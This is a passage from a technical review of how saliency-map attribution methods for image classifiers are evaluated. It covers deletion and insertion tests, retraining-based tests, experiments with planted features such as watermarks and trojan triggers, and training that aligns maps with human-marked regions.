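The scores also come from different experiments. Cooper and colleagues measured insertion and deletion on 1,000 random samples but took the pointing-game scores, except HiPe's, from earlier papers. Those papers don't always agree. Petsiuk and colleagues' figures for ResNet50 on COCO rank deconvolution above the input gradient, which reverses the order of the bottom two. Using that order would change the correlation with deletion only from −0.08 to 0.02, so the lack of correlation doesn't depend on which order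 is used.

Guided backpropagation's tie on the perturbation tests, which use no human labels, may show a weakness of the tests more than a strength of the method. Nie and colleagues showed that its maps partly copy the picture and hardly depend on the class being explained. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that insertion and deletion don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. A map that marks all the fine detail in a photograph could therefore do well for "dog", because hiding the detail makes every object harder to recognise.

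### Pictures unlike any the network has seen

The main objection to deletion, as to occlusion, is that the score may fall because a half-erased photograph doesn't look like anything in the training data, rather than because the model has lost evidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a trained ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still in the picture, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

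The damage depends on how the hidden pixels are arranged, so it doesn't affect every method equally. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) hid pixels of ImageNet photographs and recorded VGG-16's scores. At first, hiding random pixels lowered the score faster than hiding the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Judged by this early drop, a deletion test would rank a random map above Grad-CAM's.

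Wang and Wang noticed that the input gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, whose top pixels are scattered like random ones, always beat methods that mark connected areas. To separate the effect of scatter from the choice of region, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and hid them in random order. The score fell faster than when they hid random pixels from the whole picture, so Grad-CAM had found a region that mattered. But it also fell faster than when they followed Grad-CAM's own order, so hiding scattered pixels within that region did more damage than hiding connected areas.

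However, scattered pixels don't guarantee a good score. The input gradient's pixels are scattered, yet it has the worst deletion area in Cooper and colleagues' COCO table. The two experiments used different networks and photographs, and it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

Strange pictures can also push a probability up. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite work in which a classifier of handwritten digits gave an answer with 91% confidence for an image of pure noise. They propose multiplying each probability by an "inlier score" between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the altered picture still resembles the training data:

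inlier score = (h(altered) − h(blank)) / (h(original) − h(blank))

Here h measures how closely the network's internal features for a picture match the nearest class, and "blank" is the picture with every pixel covered. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The adjustment reduces unjustified confidence in strange pictures. But multiplying by a number no greater than 1 can't raise a probability, so the adjustment can't undo a drop caused by the strangeness itself. Such drops are the main worry with deletion.

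### The fill can decide the winner

Many attribution methods hide parts of the picture, as the insertion and deletion tests do. Cooper and colleagues expected HiPe to do well because of this similarity. It came first on insertion, but on deletion it was seventh of nine on COCO. This may be because HiPe replaces a region with its own average colour, which is closer to the blur used in insertion than to the constant value used in deletion.

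Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, tested this kind of advantage directly with 100 handwritten digits from MNIST. They compared two methods of computing Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over many combinations of the other pixels. One method removed pixels by setting them to zero. The other used a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original network's outputs when parts of the picture are missing. They ran the deletion and insertion tests once with each way of removing pixels. They tracked the network's error instead of its probability, so a large area under the curve is good for deletion and a small one is good for insertion.

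| How the test removes pixels | Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to zero | Zeros | 10.286 | 0.134 |
| Sets them to zero | Surrogate | 4.443 | 0.347 |
| Uses the surrogate | Zeros | 0.466 | 0.100 |
| Uses the surrogate | Surrogate | 3.151 | 0.014 |

Each method scores best when the test removes pixels the way the method does. The digits and the original network were the same throughout, so neither test alone shows which method is more faithful. Each map could be called accurate for its own kind of removal, but someone still has to choose, on grounds other than the score, which kind of removal the explanation should be about.

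Like HiPe, the method that uses zeros can't assign any importance to the blank background of an MNIST digit, not even to the gap at the top of a 4 that distinguishes it from a 9. A deletion test that also fills deleted pixels with zeros can't reveal this omission.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) also concludes, from theory and examples, that deletion and insertion rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the fill. Wang and Wang note that nobody has found a fill that provably carries no information.

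The tests may also measure something a method was not designed to measure. Suppose a network computes 5x + y for the input x = 0.1, y = 2. The gradient ranks x first, because a small change in x has five times the effect of the same change in y. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.5, while setting y to zero lowers it by 2, so a deletion test scores the gradient's ranking as wrong. Wang and Wang argue that it makes little sense to grade a measure of sensitivity on how well it predicts the effect of removal.

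### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of strange pictures. They computed a map for every image in the training and test sets, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, their strangeness should no longer lower its accuracy. If accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels probably carried information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones.

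One check used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy soon fell, as if the informative features had gone first. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

Hooker and colleagues then applied ROAR to three collections of photographs, hiding between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each setting. The input gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad's averaged maps did worse than a single map. Two variants did much better than random, one that squares the maps before averaging them and another, VarGrad, that measures how much they vary.

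But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network ROAR evaluates isn't the one the maps were meant to explain, and that accuracy may not fall if other features carry the same information. For the network that recognises pomeranians by the tennis ball, a faithful map marks the ball, so ROAR removes it from every picture. The new network then learns to use the dog's face and is just as accurate. The map would score badly, even though it was right about the original network. So ROAR measures whether the marked pixels hold information that is hard to replace, which isn't the same as faithfulness.

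Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and the retrained network may learn from the holes left by erased pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR erases it, and the new network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the map a low score.

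They express the problem in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing tells us about another. Let C be the label, M the pattern of removed pixels, and x′ the picture after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values that remain, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the hole. The third term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the fill is so conspicuous that anyone could reconstruct the hole from the picture, because M then adds no information to the picture.

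### Filling the holes less conspicuously

Rong and colleagues therefore fill each removed pixel with a mixture of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed areas hard to detect. They call their test ROAD, for "remove and debias". They report that with this fill, skipping the retraining doesn't change the results significantly and saves up to 99% of the computation. The fill also makes the ranking of methods depend less on whether the test removes the most or the least important pixels first. Under ROAR, the two orders often gave contradictory rankings.

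The 2025 survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that popular scores, including ROAD, still vary a good deal between models, datasets and even stages of training.

Both ROAR and ROAD also favour blurry maps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). An earlier experiment had suggested this. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that makes detailed maps, but found that Grad-CAM did slightly better than this method under ROAR on CIFAR-10. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps, even though smoothing a finished map uses no further information about the network.

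So the tests favour opposite kinds of map. In Wang and Wang's experiment, without retraining, scattered pixels did more damage than solid areas, while ROAR and ROAD favour smooth maps. A detailed map could therefore rank above its blurred copy in one test and below it in another. Smoothness can also help in the pointing game, as Zhang and colleagues found when they blurred some of their maps. A smooth map may do well in both the pointing game and ROAR because of the blur, so agreement between the two tests is weaker evidence than it looks.

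### Breast scans in 2026

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the fill matters for a recent medical classifier, a vision transformer that processes MRI scans slice by slice. Each of their 1,022 scans showed one breast and was labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They trained the network on 792 scans and tested the maps on 116 others, removing 5% of the patches at each step.

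They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a single intensity: an extreme black, an extreme white (both outside the range of real scans), or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion areas for a random ranking and four attribution methods. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

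| Deletion area (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, none of the four methods is clearly better than a random ranking. Every method's 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the random ranking, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. The patches are so extreme that they apparently disrupt the network wherever they are placed. With attention masking, all four methods are clearly better than random.

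In Poolpol and colleagues' study, the fill mainly changed how well the test separated the methods and had much less effect on their order. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM lead under all four fills. They change places, but their intervals overlap every time. Grad-SAM is ahead of HiResCAM throughout. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the fill, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

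They also found that part of a method's advantage can come from knowing which label to explain. When they averaged each method's maps over the three labels, Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Plain attention maps, which don't depend on the label, scored 0.407. Comparing label-specific Grad-CAM with plain attention therefore tests both how well a method finds important patches and whether it can tell the labels apart.

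In the study's example of a malignant scan, all the label-specific methods highlighted the lesion, though Grad-CAM did so more diffusely. A radiologist might have accepted any of these maps, yet the methods' deletion areas differed considerably across the test set. The study covers only one task and one kind of network, with an accuracy of 57%. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate network. Attention masking also works only for transformers, so it can't settle the older disputes about convolutional networks.

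Researchers have begun to build methods around these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents one that directly optimizes the insertion and deletion areas, though it acknowledges that such scores can be sensitive to the settings. It grades methods by the insertion area minus the deletion area, and checks the best ones with a second measure, the smallest alteration that changes the predicted class. A method designed for a test will probably do well on it, just as a method tuned on the pointing game will get better at landing on objects. To find out whether its maps are right, experimenters need a case where they already know what the network relies on, for example because they planted the feature themselves.

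## What do maps show when the model's evidence is known?

To plant a feature, experimenters build the training data so that they know in advance what predicts the label. Suppose they want a classifier that answers "pomeranian" because of a tennis ball. They could proceed as follows:

1. Label a picture "pomeranian" whenever it contains a ball, whatever breed of dog it shows, so that only the ball predicts the label.
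2. Train a network, then remove the ball from some pictures and add it to others. If the output follows the ball, the network uses it.
3. Compute the saliency maps and see whether they mark the ball or the dog.

The check in step 2 matters because a network can pick up a clue that the experimenters overlooked. If the check succeeds, the most influential point is never on the dog, so q is zero in the model of the pointing game. The expected score is then (1 − a₂)b, so every hit on the dog is a mistake and a perfectly faithful method scores zero.

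A map can fail this test by missing the ball or by marking the dog anyway. A noisy method will sometimes miss the ball without favouring anything else, so only marking the dog is direct evidence that a method favours what people expect. Even then, the method may favour anything conspicuous. A good experiment therefore also includes a conspicuous object that nobody would name as evidence.

### A dot beside the fire hydrant

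To test D-RISE, which adapts RISE's random masks to object detectors, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, put a coloured dot on a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO photographs. They then trained the detector YOLOv3 on these images. On photographs without dots, its average precision was 10.96% below its usual level for hydrants and 12.69% below for stop signs. The other categories were unaffected, so the detector had come to rely partly on the dots.

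When the dot was moved far from the hydrant in one picture, the detector reported a second hydrant in the background, and the D-RISE map for this error marked the dot. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot at the top left corner, where the dot had been in training. D-RISE therefore found the planted feature, at least in these examples. On the ordinary detector, it scored 97% in the pointing game with boxes, so a method that is good at landing on objects can still mark something else when the detector uses it.

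For a biased detector like this one, Petsiuk and colleagues write in the same paper, a faithful map should highlight the important context.

They don't report how often the maps found the dot, and one of their examples is ambiguous. The detector mistook a real hydrant for a bottle, which they attribute to the hydrant's bottle-like top in the main text but to the dot in the figure caption. The detector also lost only about a tenth of its precision without the dot, so it must still have been using the hydrant, and a map that marked the hydrant wouldn't be wrong.

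### Sixteen methods and a blank map

In 2023, Casper and colleagues compared 16 methods on trojaned networks, which give a chosen label whenever a small patch, the trigger, appears in the picture. They measured each map's average pixel-by-pixel distance from the correct map, which was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually came closer to the correct map than an edge detector did. But all except occlusion, the sliding grey square from 2013, usually did worse than a blank map, which is 0 everywhere.

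A map can score worse than a blank map and still be informative. Suppose the trigger covers 1,000 of a picture's 50,176 pixels, so the blank map is wrong by 1 on each of those 1,000 pixels. A map that marks 400 of the trigger's pixels and 700 others is wrong by 1 on 600 + 700 = 1,300 pixels, so it scores worse. Yet it marks 40% of the trigger and only 1.4% of the rest of the picture, which would probably be enough to draw a viewer's attention to the trigger. Casper acknowledges that a map can be informative without matching the trigger exactly. He adds that the blank map is still a weak baseline, because a map that marks one trigger pixel and nothing else beats it.

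The distance adds up the pixels a map misses and the pixels it marks wrongly. It can't show which mistake was more common, or whether the wrongly marked pixels were on the object a person would name. So the comparison is evidence that the maps are inaccurate, but not that they are biased towards human expectation.

### Would the map mark the feature anyway?

Finding a planted feature proves little if the method would highlight the same feature for a network that ignores it. This doubt applies to one of the best-known successes of saliency maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark was more common in one class than in the other. Researchers concluded that the map showed what the network had learned.

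Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this conclusion on three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the label. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

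The networks trained on the uneven version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the chance that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat, was 0.92 on pictures similar to their training set but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each unmarked test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture.

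This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, regardless of the network's training data. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains.

| Method | Watermark present in the test picture | Watermark predicted the label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP, a relative of integrated gradients | 63% | 2% |
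| LRP, ε version | 67% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ version | 54% | 3% |

The first column covers all three kinds of network, and the second compares only those trained with watermarks. The networks trained without watermarks produced the highest ratios. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it as a shortcut.

In the uneven version, the watermark always appeared in the same corner, so its absence there was evidence for "cat". Yet the maps gave the unmarked corner only average importance.

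A map that marks a watermark the model doesn't use seems to highlight conspicuous things. It isn't matching human expectation, because nobody would point to a watermark to explain "dog". But photographed objects are often conspicuous too, so the same tendency would raise b in the pointing game.

Some of the marks on the watermark may still be correct by the standard of faithfulness, which requires only that the output depend on a feature. If a pale watermark covers a dog's ear, a network may have to detect the watermark in order to discount it, and so uses it even though the watermark doesn't predict the label. The networks trained without watermarks were also slightly worse at telling dogs from cats when half the pictures had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs. Clark and colleagues hold that a feature deserves importance only if it is statistically associated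 with the label, a stricter standard that suits someone who is looking for shortcuts.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but with GradientSHAP and the ε version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. With deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP, the watermark still raised it. The reversal probably happened because some methods in effect compare the picture with one whose values are all zero. A pale watermark is far from zero under the usual encoding and close to it under the reversed one. Such a map may accurately reflect that comparison, but few viewers would guess that it depends on how brightness is encoded.

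### A dog in the bedroom

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, came closer to testing human expectation, because the irrelevant thing in their pictures was a recognisable object. They pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, making 1,000 pictures for each combination. They trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed the object or the scene to see what each network used.

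| Accuracy | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object removed | 9.7% | 95.5% |
| Scene replaced with grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%, so each network relied almost entirely on its own part of the picture. The scene network did slightly better without the objects. If a map for the scene network gives a dog more importance than the piece of bedroom it covers, the map is therefore highlighting something the network hardly used. Grad-CAM and the plain input gradient made this mistake least often.

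In a further test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's score for any label. In one example, the vector of scores had a length of 31.9 and moved by a distance of 0.2. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient still gave the dog's area much higher importance in over 80% of the pictures. In their published examples, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM all clearly highlight the dog.

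Of the experiments with planted features discussed here, this one gives the clearest evidence that methods highlight an object the network doesn't need. But the dog's pixels may still have affected a score, with some raising it and others lowering it by the same amount. In that case the dog would look important even if the method was right about every pixel, because Yang and Kim kept only the positive values of each map.

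A person also wouldn't mark the highlighted object to explain the label. For "bedroom", they would point to the bed. The methods highlighted something people notice, which is closer to what "saliency" means in the study of human vision.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the dog was as a clue to the scene. They put a dog in every picture of a bamboo forest, then added dogs to more and more of the other nine kinds of scene. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every kind of scene had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The dog should therefore fade from the maps as it becomes more common, and it did in the Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges throughout, which was roughly right when only bamboo forests had dogs but wrong when every kind of scene did.

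### Letters and boxes

If a method is biased towards what people expect, its maps should highlight the expected object more than other visible things. An experiment in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2021) allows a rough comparison. Its pictures are black squares, 64 pixels wide, with up to three white shapes in random places: a letter A or B, a 10-by-10 box and a 4-by-4 box. The letter stands for the object a person would name, and the boxes stand for spurious features. The idea came from a network that might recognise a baseball bat by the hitter and the glove.

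Kim and colleagues trained networks on seven rules. To check that each network had learned its rule, they tested it on every combination of shapes, and it was almost always right. They then measured what share of each map's saliency fell on the relevant shapes, counting more than half as a success.

Under the two simplest rules, the label depended only on the letter or only on the large box. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT (which compares the network's internal responses with those for a reference picture) did well on average, but the input gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT was the only method that succeeded with every combination of shapes under both rules.

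When the large box decided the label, adding a letter drew saliency away from the box. When the letter decided the label, adding the box drew saliency away from the letter in the same way. The first result alone would be consistent with a pull towards human expectation, but together the results seem to show that any additional shape drew saliency, not just the expected one.

The successes are also less impressive when the relevant shape is large. If the large box decides the label and the small box is also present, a map that copied the picture would put 86% (100/116) of its saliency on the large box. It would count as a success without using any information from the network.

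The other five rules involved more than one shape. Under one, the label was 1 if both boxes were present and 0 if only the large one was. If the large box was absent, the letter determined the label. Every method did worse on these rules. The ε version of LRP succeeded with every combination under the rule that required both boxes, but no method did so under any of the other four. Maps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, marked almost every shape whatever the rule, so a viewer couldn't have worked out the rule from them. The methods did mark the relevant shapes to some extent, but they also marked irrelevant ones, sometimes more strongly.

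Even in this simple world, it isn't always clear what a correct map should mark. Under the rule just described, a picture with only the large box is labeled 0 because the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues expect the map to mark the large box. Adding a small box would change the label, but an absent box has no pixels to mark.

### Marking the place where evidence could have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found another reason why maps mark irrelevant things. Each picture in their BlockMNIST data has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other always contains the same kind of square pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers. Yet input gradients, integrated gradients, LRP,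 guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion all marked both the digit and the pattern.

Shah and colleagues call the cause "feature leakage": a map for one picture also marks the places where other pictures have their evidence. A simplified version of their argument uses a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, all the others are 0, and the label is the sign of the number that isn't 0. A network could get every label right by adding up the first five numbers. The gradient of this sum is

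1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

for every list, wherever the +1 or −1 happens to be. This is correct as a statement about small changes, since changing any of the first five numbers would change the sum. But a viewer would take it to mean that the four zeros among them had contributed to the answer. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can behave in the same way.

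If their explanation is right, the problem should disappear when the digit is always in the same place. When they put the digit in the top block of every picture, the gradient maps marked it and not the pattern. The other methods improved too, except that LRP still marked the pattern for one of the networks.

Leakage may not explain every case. Occlusion covers what is in the picture, so it shouldn't respond to evidence that isn't there. But the check on the pattern recorded only whether the network's answer changed. Covering part of the pattern could have changed the score without changing the answer, in which case the occlusion map would have been correct to mark that part.

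BlockMNIST gives no evidence that maps favor what people expect. The network relies on the digit and people would look there too, so a map that marks the pattern agrees less with both. A localization score would be a fair test here because q is 1.

The same method can be reliable for one network and unreliable for another, even when both classify almost every picture correctly. Shah and colleagues also trained networks to resist small changes designed to mislead them, which is called adversarial training. The gradient maps of these networks marked only the digit, and so did the maps of most other methods.

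### When the viewer doesn't know what to look for

In all these experiments, the people judging the maps knew what the maps should show, but developers who use maps to look for spurious features usually don't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on planted features and tested whether an explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't know about the feature. They tried saliency maps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training pictures that influenced a prediction. None was effective, and they did worst on features that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

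They found that attribution methods can miss the planted feature and can also suggest that the network relies on a spurious feature when it doesn't. Neither failure is a bias towards the object, since a person wouldn't choose a spurious feature as evidence for the label.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and proposes that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown. It compares explanations of networks that have learned such a feature with explanations of networks that haven't. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation contains information about the feature. But a developer normally has one network and no clean copy to compare it with, so even if an explanation passes the test, the developer might not notice the problem from a single map.

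Like the contrast in the COVID-19 X-rays, a planted feature can lack a specific location. In a second study, Clark and colleagues darkened half of their animal pictures and brightened half of their vehicle pictures. The networks learned to use brightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer predicted the label. The researchers measured the share of importance that each method gave to lightness rather than hue and saturation. For every method except deconvolution, lightness got a larger share in brighter pictures, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness.

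### From planted features to photographs

The usual objection to these experiments is that planted features, such as a blue dot that looks the same every time, are simpler and stronger than natural ones, such as a lawn that varies from picture to picture. Yang and Kim reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, and Kim and colleagues regard their results as a rough upper limit on how well a method will do in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell well short of success, even under the simple rules.

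This reply holds for a method's failures but not for its successes. Clark and colleagues argue that a method may score well on a benchmark because the planted feature is striking. A method that marks bright patches will mark a bright trigger whether or not the network uses it. A fair benchmark should therefore include a second network that ignores the same feature, as the experiments with watermarks and pasted objects do. Even a failure on a benchmark may not always predict a failure on photographs. Yang and Kim's adjusted dog is an artificial pattern, and a method that marks it might still correctly ignore an ordinary dog.

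The other main objection is that a network may use several cues at once. The watermark networks still had an AUROC of 0.86 on pictures without watermarks, so they must also have learned something about cats and dogs. For such a network, a map that marks both the dog and the watermark could be right, and a test that counts saliency on the dog as an error would be wrong. Yang and Kim's scene network is a clearer case because removing the object did not reduce its accuracy, but such clear cases are rare with photographs.

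In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered datasets so that a single artificial feature mattered, and found deficiencies in saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation. They recommend testing new attribution methods against known evidence before anyone relies on them. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such tests should also include rules with several features, because methods that pass with one feature often fail with more.

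### Which methods do best?

No method leads in every experiment. The table compares methods that appear in at least two of them.

| | Pasted objects, Yang and Kim | BlockMNIST, Shah and colleagues | Simple rules, Kim and colleagues | Watermarks, Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Best or near best | Not tested | Fairly good | Not tested |
| Input gradient | Few false marks | Marks the irrelevant pattern | Poor | Not tested |
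| Guided backpropagation | Marks the dog regardless | Marks the irrelevant pattern | Poor | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | Marks the adjusted dog | Marks the irrelevant pattern | Good | Marks the watermark regardless |
| LRP | Not tested | Marks the irrelevant pattern | Good | Marks the watermark regardless |

The input gradient rarely marked the useless dog but did poorly with letters and boxes. This may be because the experiments score maps differently. Yang and Kim compared the same area with and without the dog, so noise elsewhere didn't matter. Kim and colleagues required more than half of the saliency to fall on the relevant shapes, which a noisy map will rarely achieve. Grad-CAM has the most consistent record of the five methods, though its coarse grid would make it a poor choice for a small trigger.

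More recent work hasn't shown any one method to be clearly best. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) extended their tests on artificial data whose labels follow logical rules built from "and" and "or". In their earlier tests with this kind of data, every method had missed some of the information needed for the classification in at least one scenario, which is the opposite error from highlighting something the model doesn't use. Clark and colleagues (2026) didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion, the two methods with the best earlier records on pasted objects and on trojan triggers, so their results don't show whether these methods would also mark an unused watermark.

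## If training makes maps match human regions, has the model changed?

Experiments with planted features check the maps of a trained network, but some researchers instead train the network until its maps highlight regions that people marked. If this training makes the network rely on those regions, researchers don't have to assume that a well-trained model uses what people would use. But the training may change the maps more than it changes what the network relies on.

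### Changing the model or changing the method

A saliency map depends on both the classifier and the attribution method, so researchers can change either one to bring the map closer to a human-marked region. Suppose a network labels an image "pomeranian" because of a tennis ball. Researchers could retrain the network with a penalty for maps that mark anything except the dog, and it might then learn to use the dog. Or they could leave the network alone and tune the attribution method to produce maps like human ones, as Liu and colleagues did. The network would then still rely on the ball, and only the map would change.

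In the simplified model of the pointing game, tuning the saliency method can change a, the chance of finding the most influential point, and b, the chance of landing on the object when it misses that point, but not q, the share of images in which the most influential point is on the object. Retraining the network can change q, but it can also change a and b, because the same method may work differently on the new network. So a higher score after retraining doesn't show that q has risen. More generally, a network can be changed so that its maps look right while its predictions stay the same.

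Better evidence comes from the network's answers. If it has stopped using the ball, removing the ball should no longer affect its accuracy.

### Penalizing gradients outside the region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty on input gradients to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one image, the loss is

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σₚ (Aₚ · ∂/∂xₚ Σₖ log yₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

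Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Aₚ is 1 if an annotator marked pixel p as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and yₖ is the probability the network gives to label k. The middle term therefore grows when a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the probabilities. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties.

Ross and colleagues penalize gradients in irrelevant places but don't reward large gradients in relevant ones. A network that is confident in its answer may have small gradients even on the evidence it uses, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

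They also found that penalizing the gradient of log probabilities worked best in practice. The case of two labels suggests why. Let p be the probability of one label and z the score that determines it. Then

dp/dz = p(1 − p)

d/dz [log p + log(1 − p)] = 1 − 2p

At p = 0.99, the first expression is about 0.01 and the second is −0.98. A penalty on the plain probability would almost vanish once the network was confident, while a penalty on log probabilities would remain.

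To test the method, Ross and colleagues placed a small grey square in a random corner of each MNIST digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% on the test, while the same design reached 96% on digits without squares. When they penalized gradients on the squares, test accuracy rose to the level of the network trained without squares.

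The test gives good evidence that the network changed, because it used the network's answers and not its maps. The penalty alone would leave some doubt, because the gradient on a feature can be zero even when removing the feature would lower the score.

Another experiment used tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training consistently led to the corner rule. Penalizing gradients at the corners made the network learn the top-row rule instead. The switch required annotations on about 1,000 images (5% of the dataset), or 50 if every training batch included some annotated images.

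The penalty can also work without human-marked regions. Ross and colleagues trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, trained another with a penalty on gradients at those pixels, and repeated the process. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks were starting to use the squares again. The procedure produces networks that rely on different features, but someone still has to decide which network uses the right ones.

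### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues, whose comparison of 84 networks found low agreement with people, also tried to raise it. In 2022 they introduced the neural harmonizer, a training method that pulls a network's gradient map towards a human map. Let S be the network's map and H the human one:

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(S))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ²

Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, so the loss compares the maps in both detail and rough outline. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so only the pattern of the above-average areas counts. For example, gradients of 0, 0, 2 and 6 would match human values of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 perfectly.

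The harmonizer is stricter than the penalty of Ross and colleagues, which lets the network use any pixels not marked as irrelevant. It also favours particular parts of the object. If people click mostly on a dog's face, the loss discourages a map that is brightest on the tail.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet, using human maps from the ClickMe game for the photographs that had them and ordinary training for the rest. On validation photographs, the correlation between a vision transformer's maps and human maps rose from about 0.19 to about 0.48, or from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between human players. Its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned with people but hardly more accurate.

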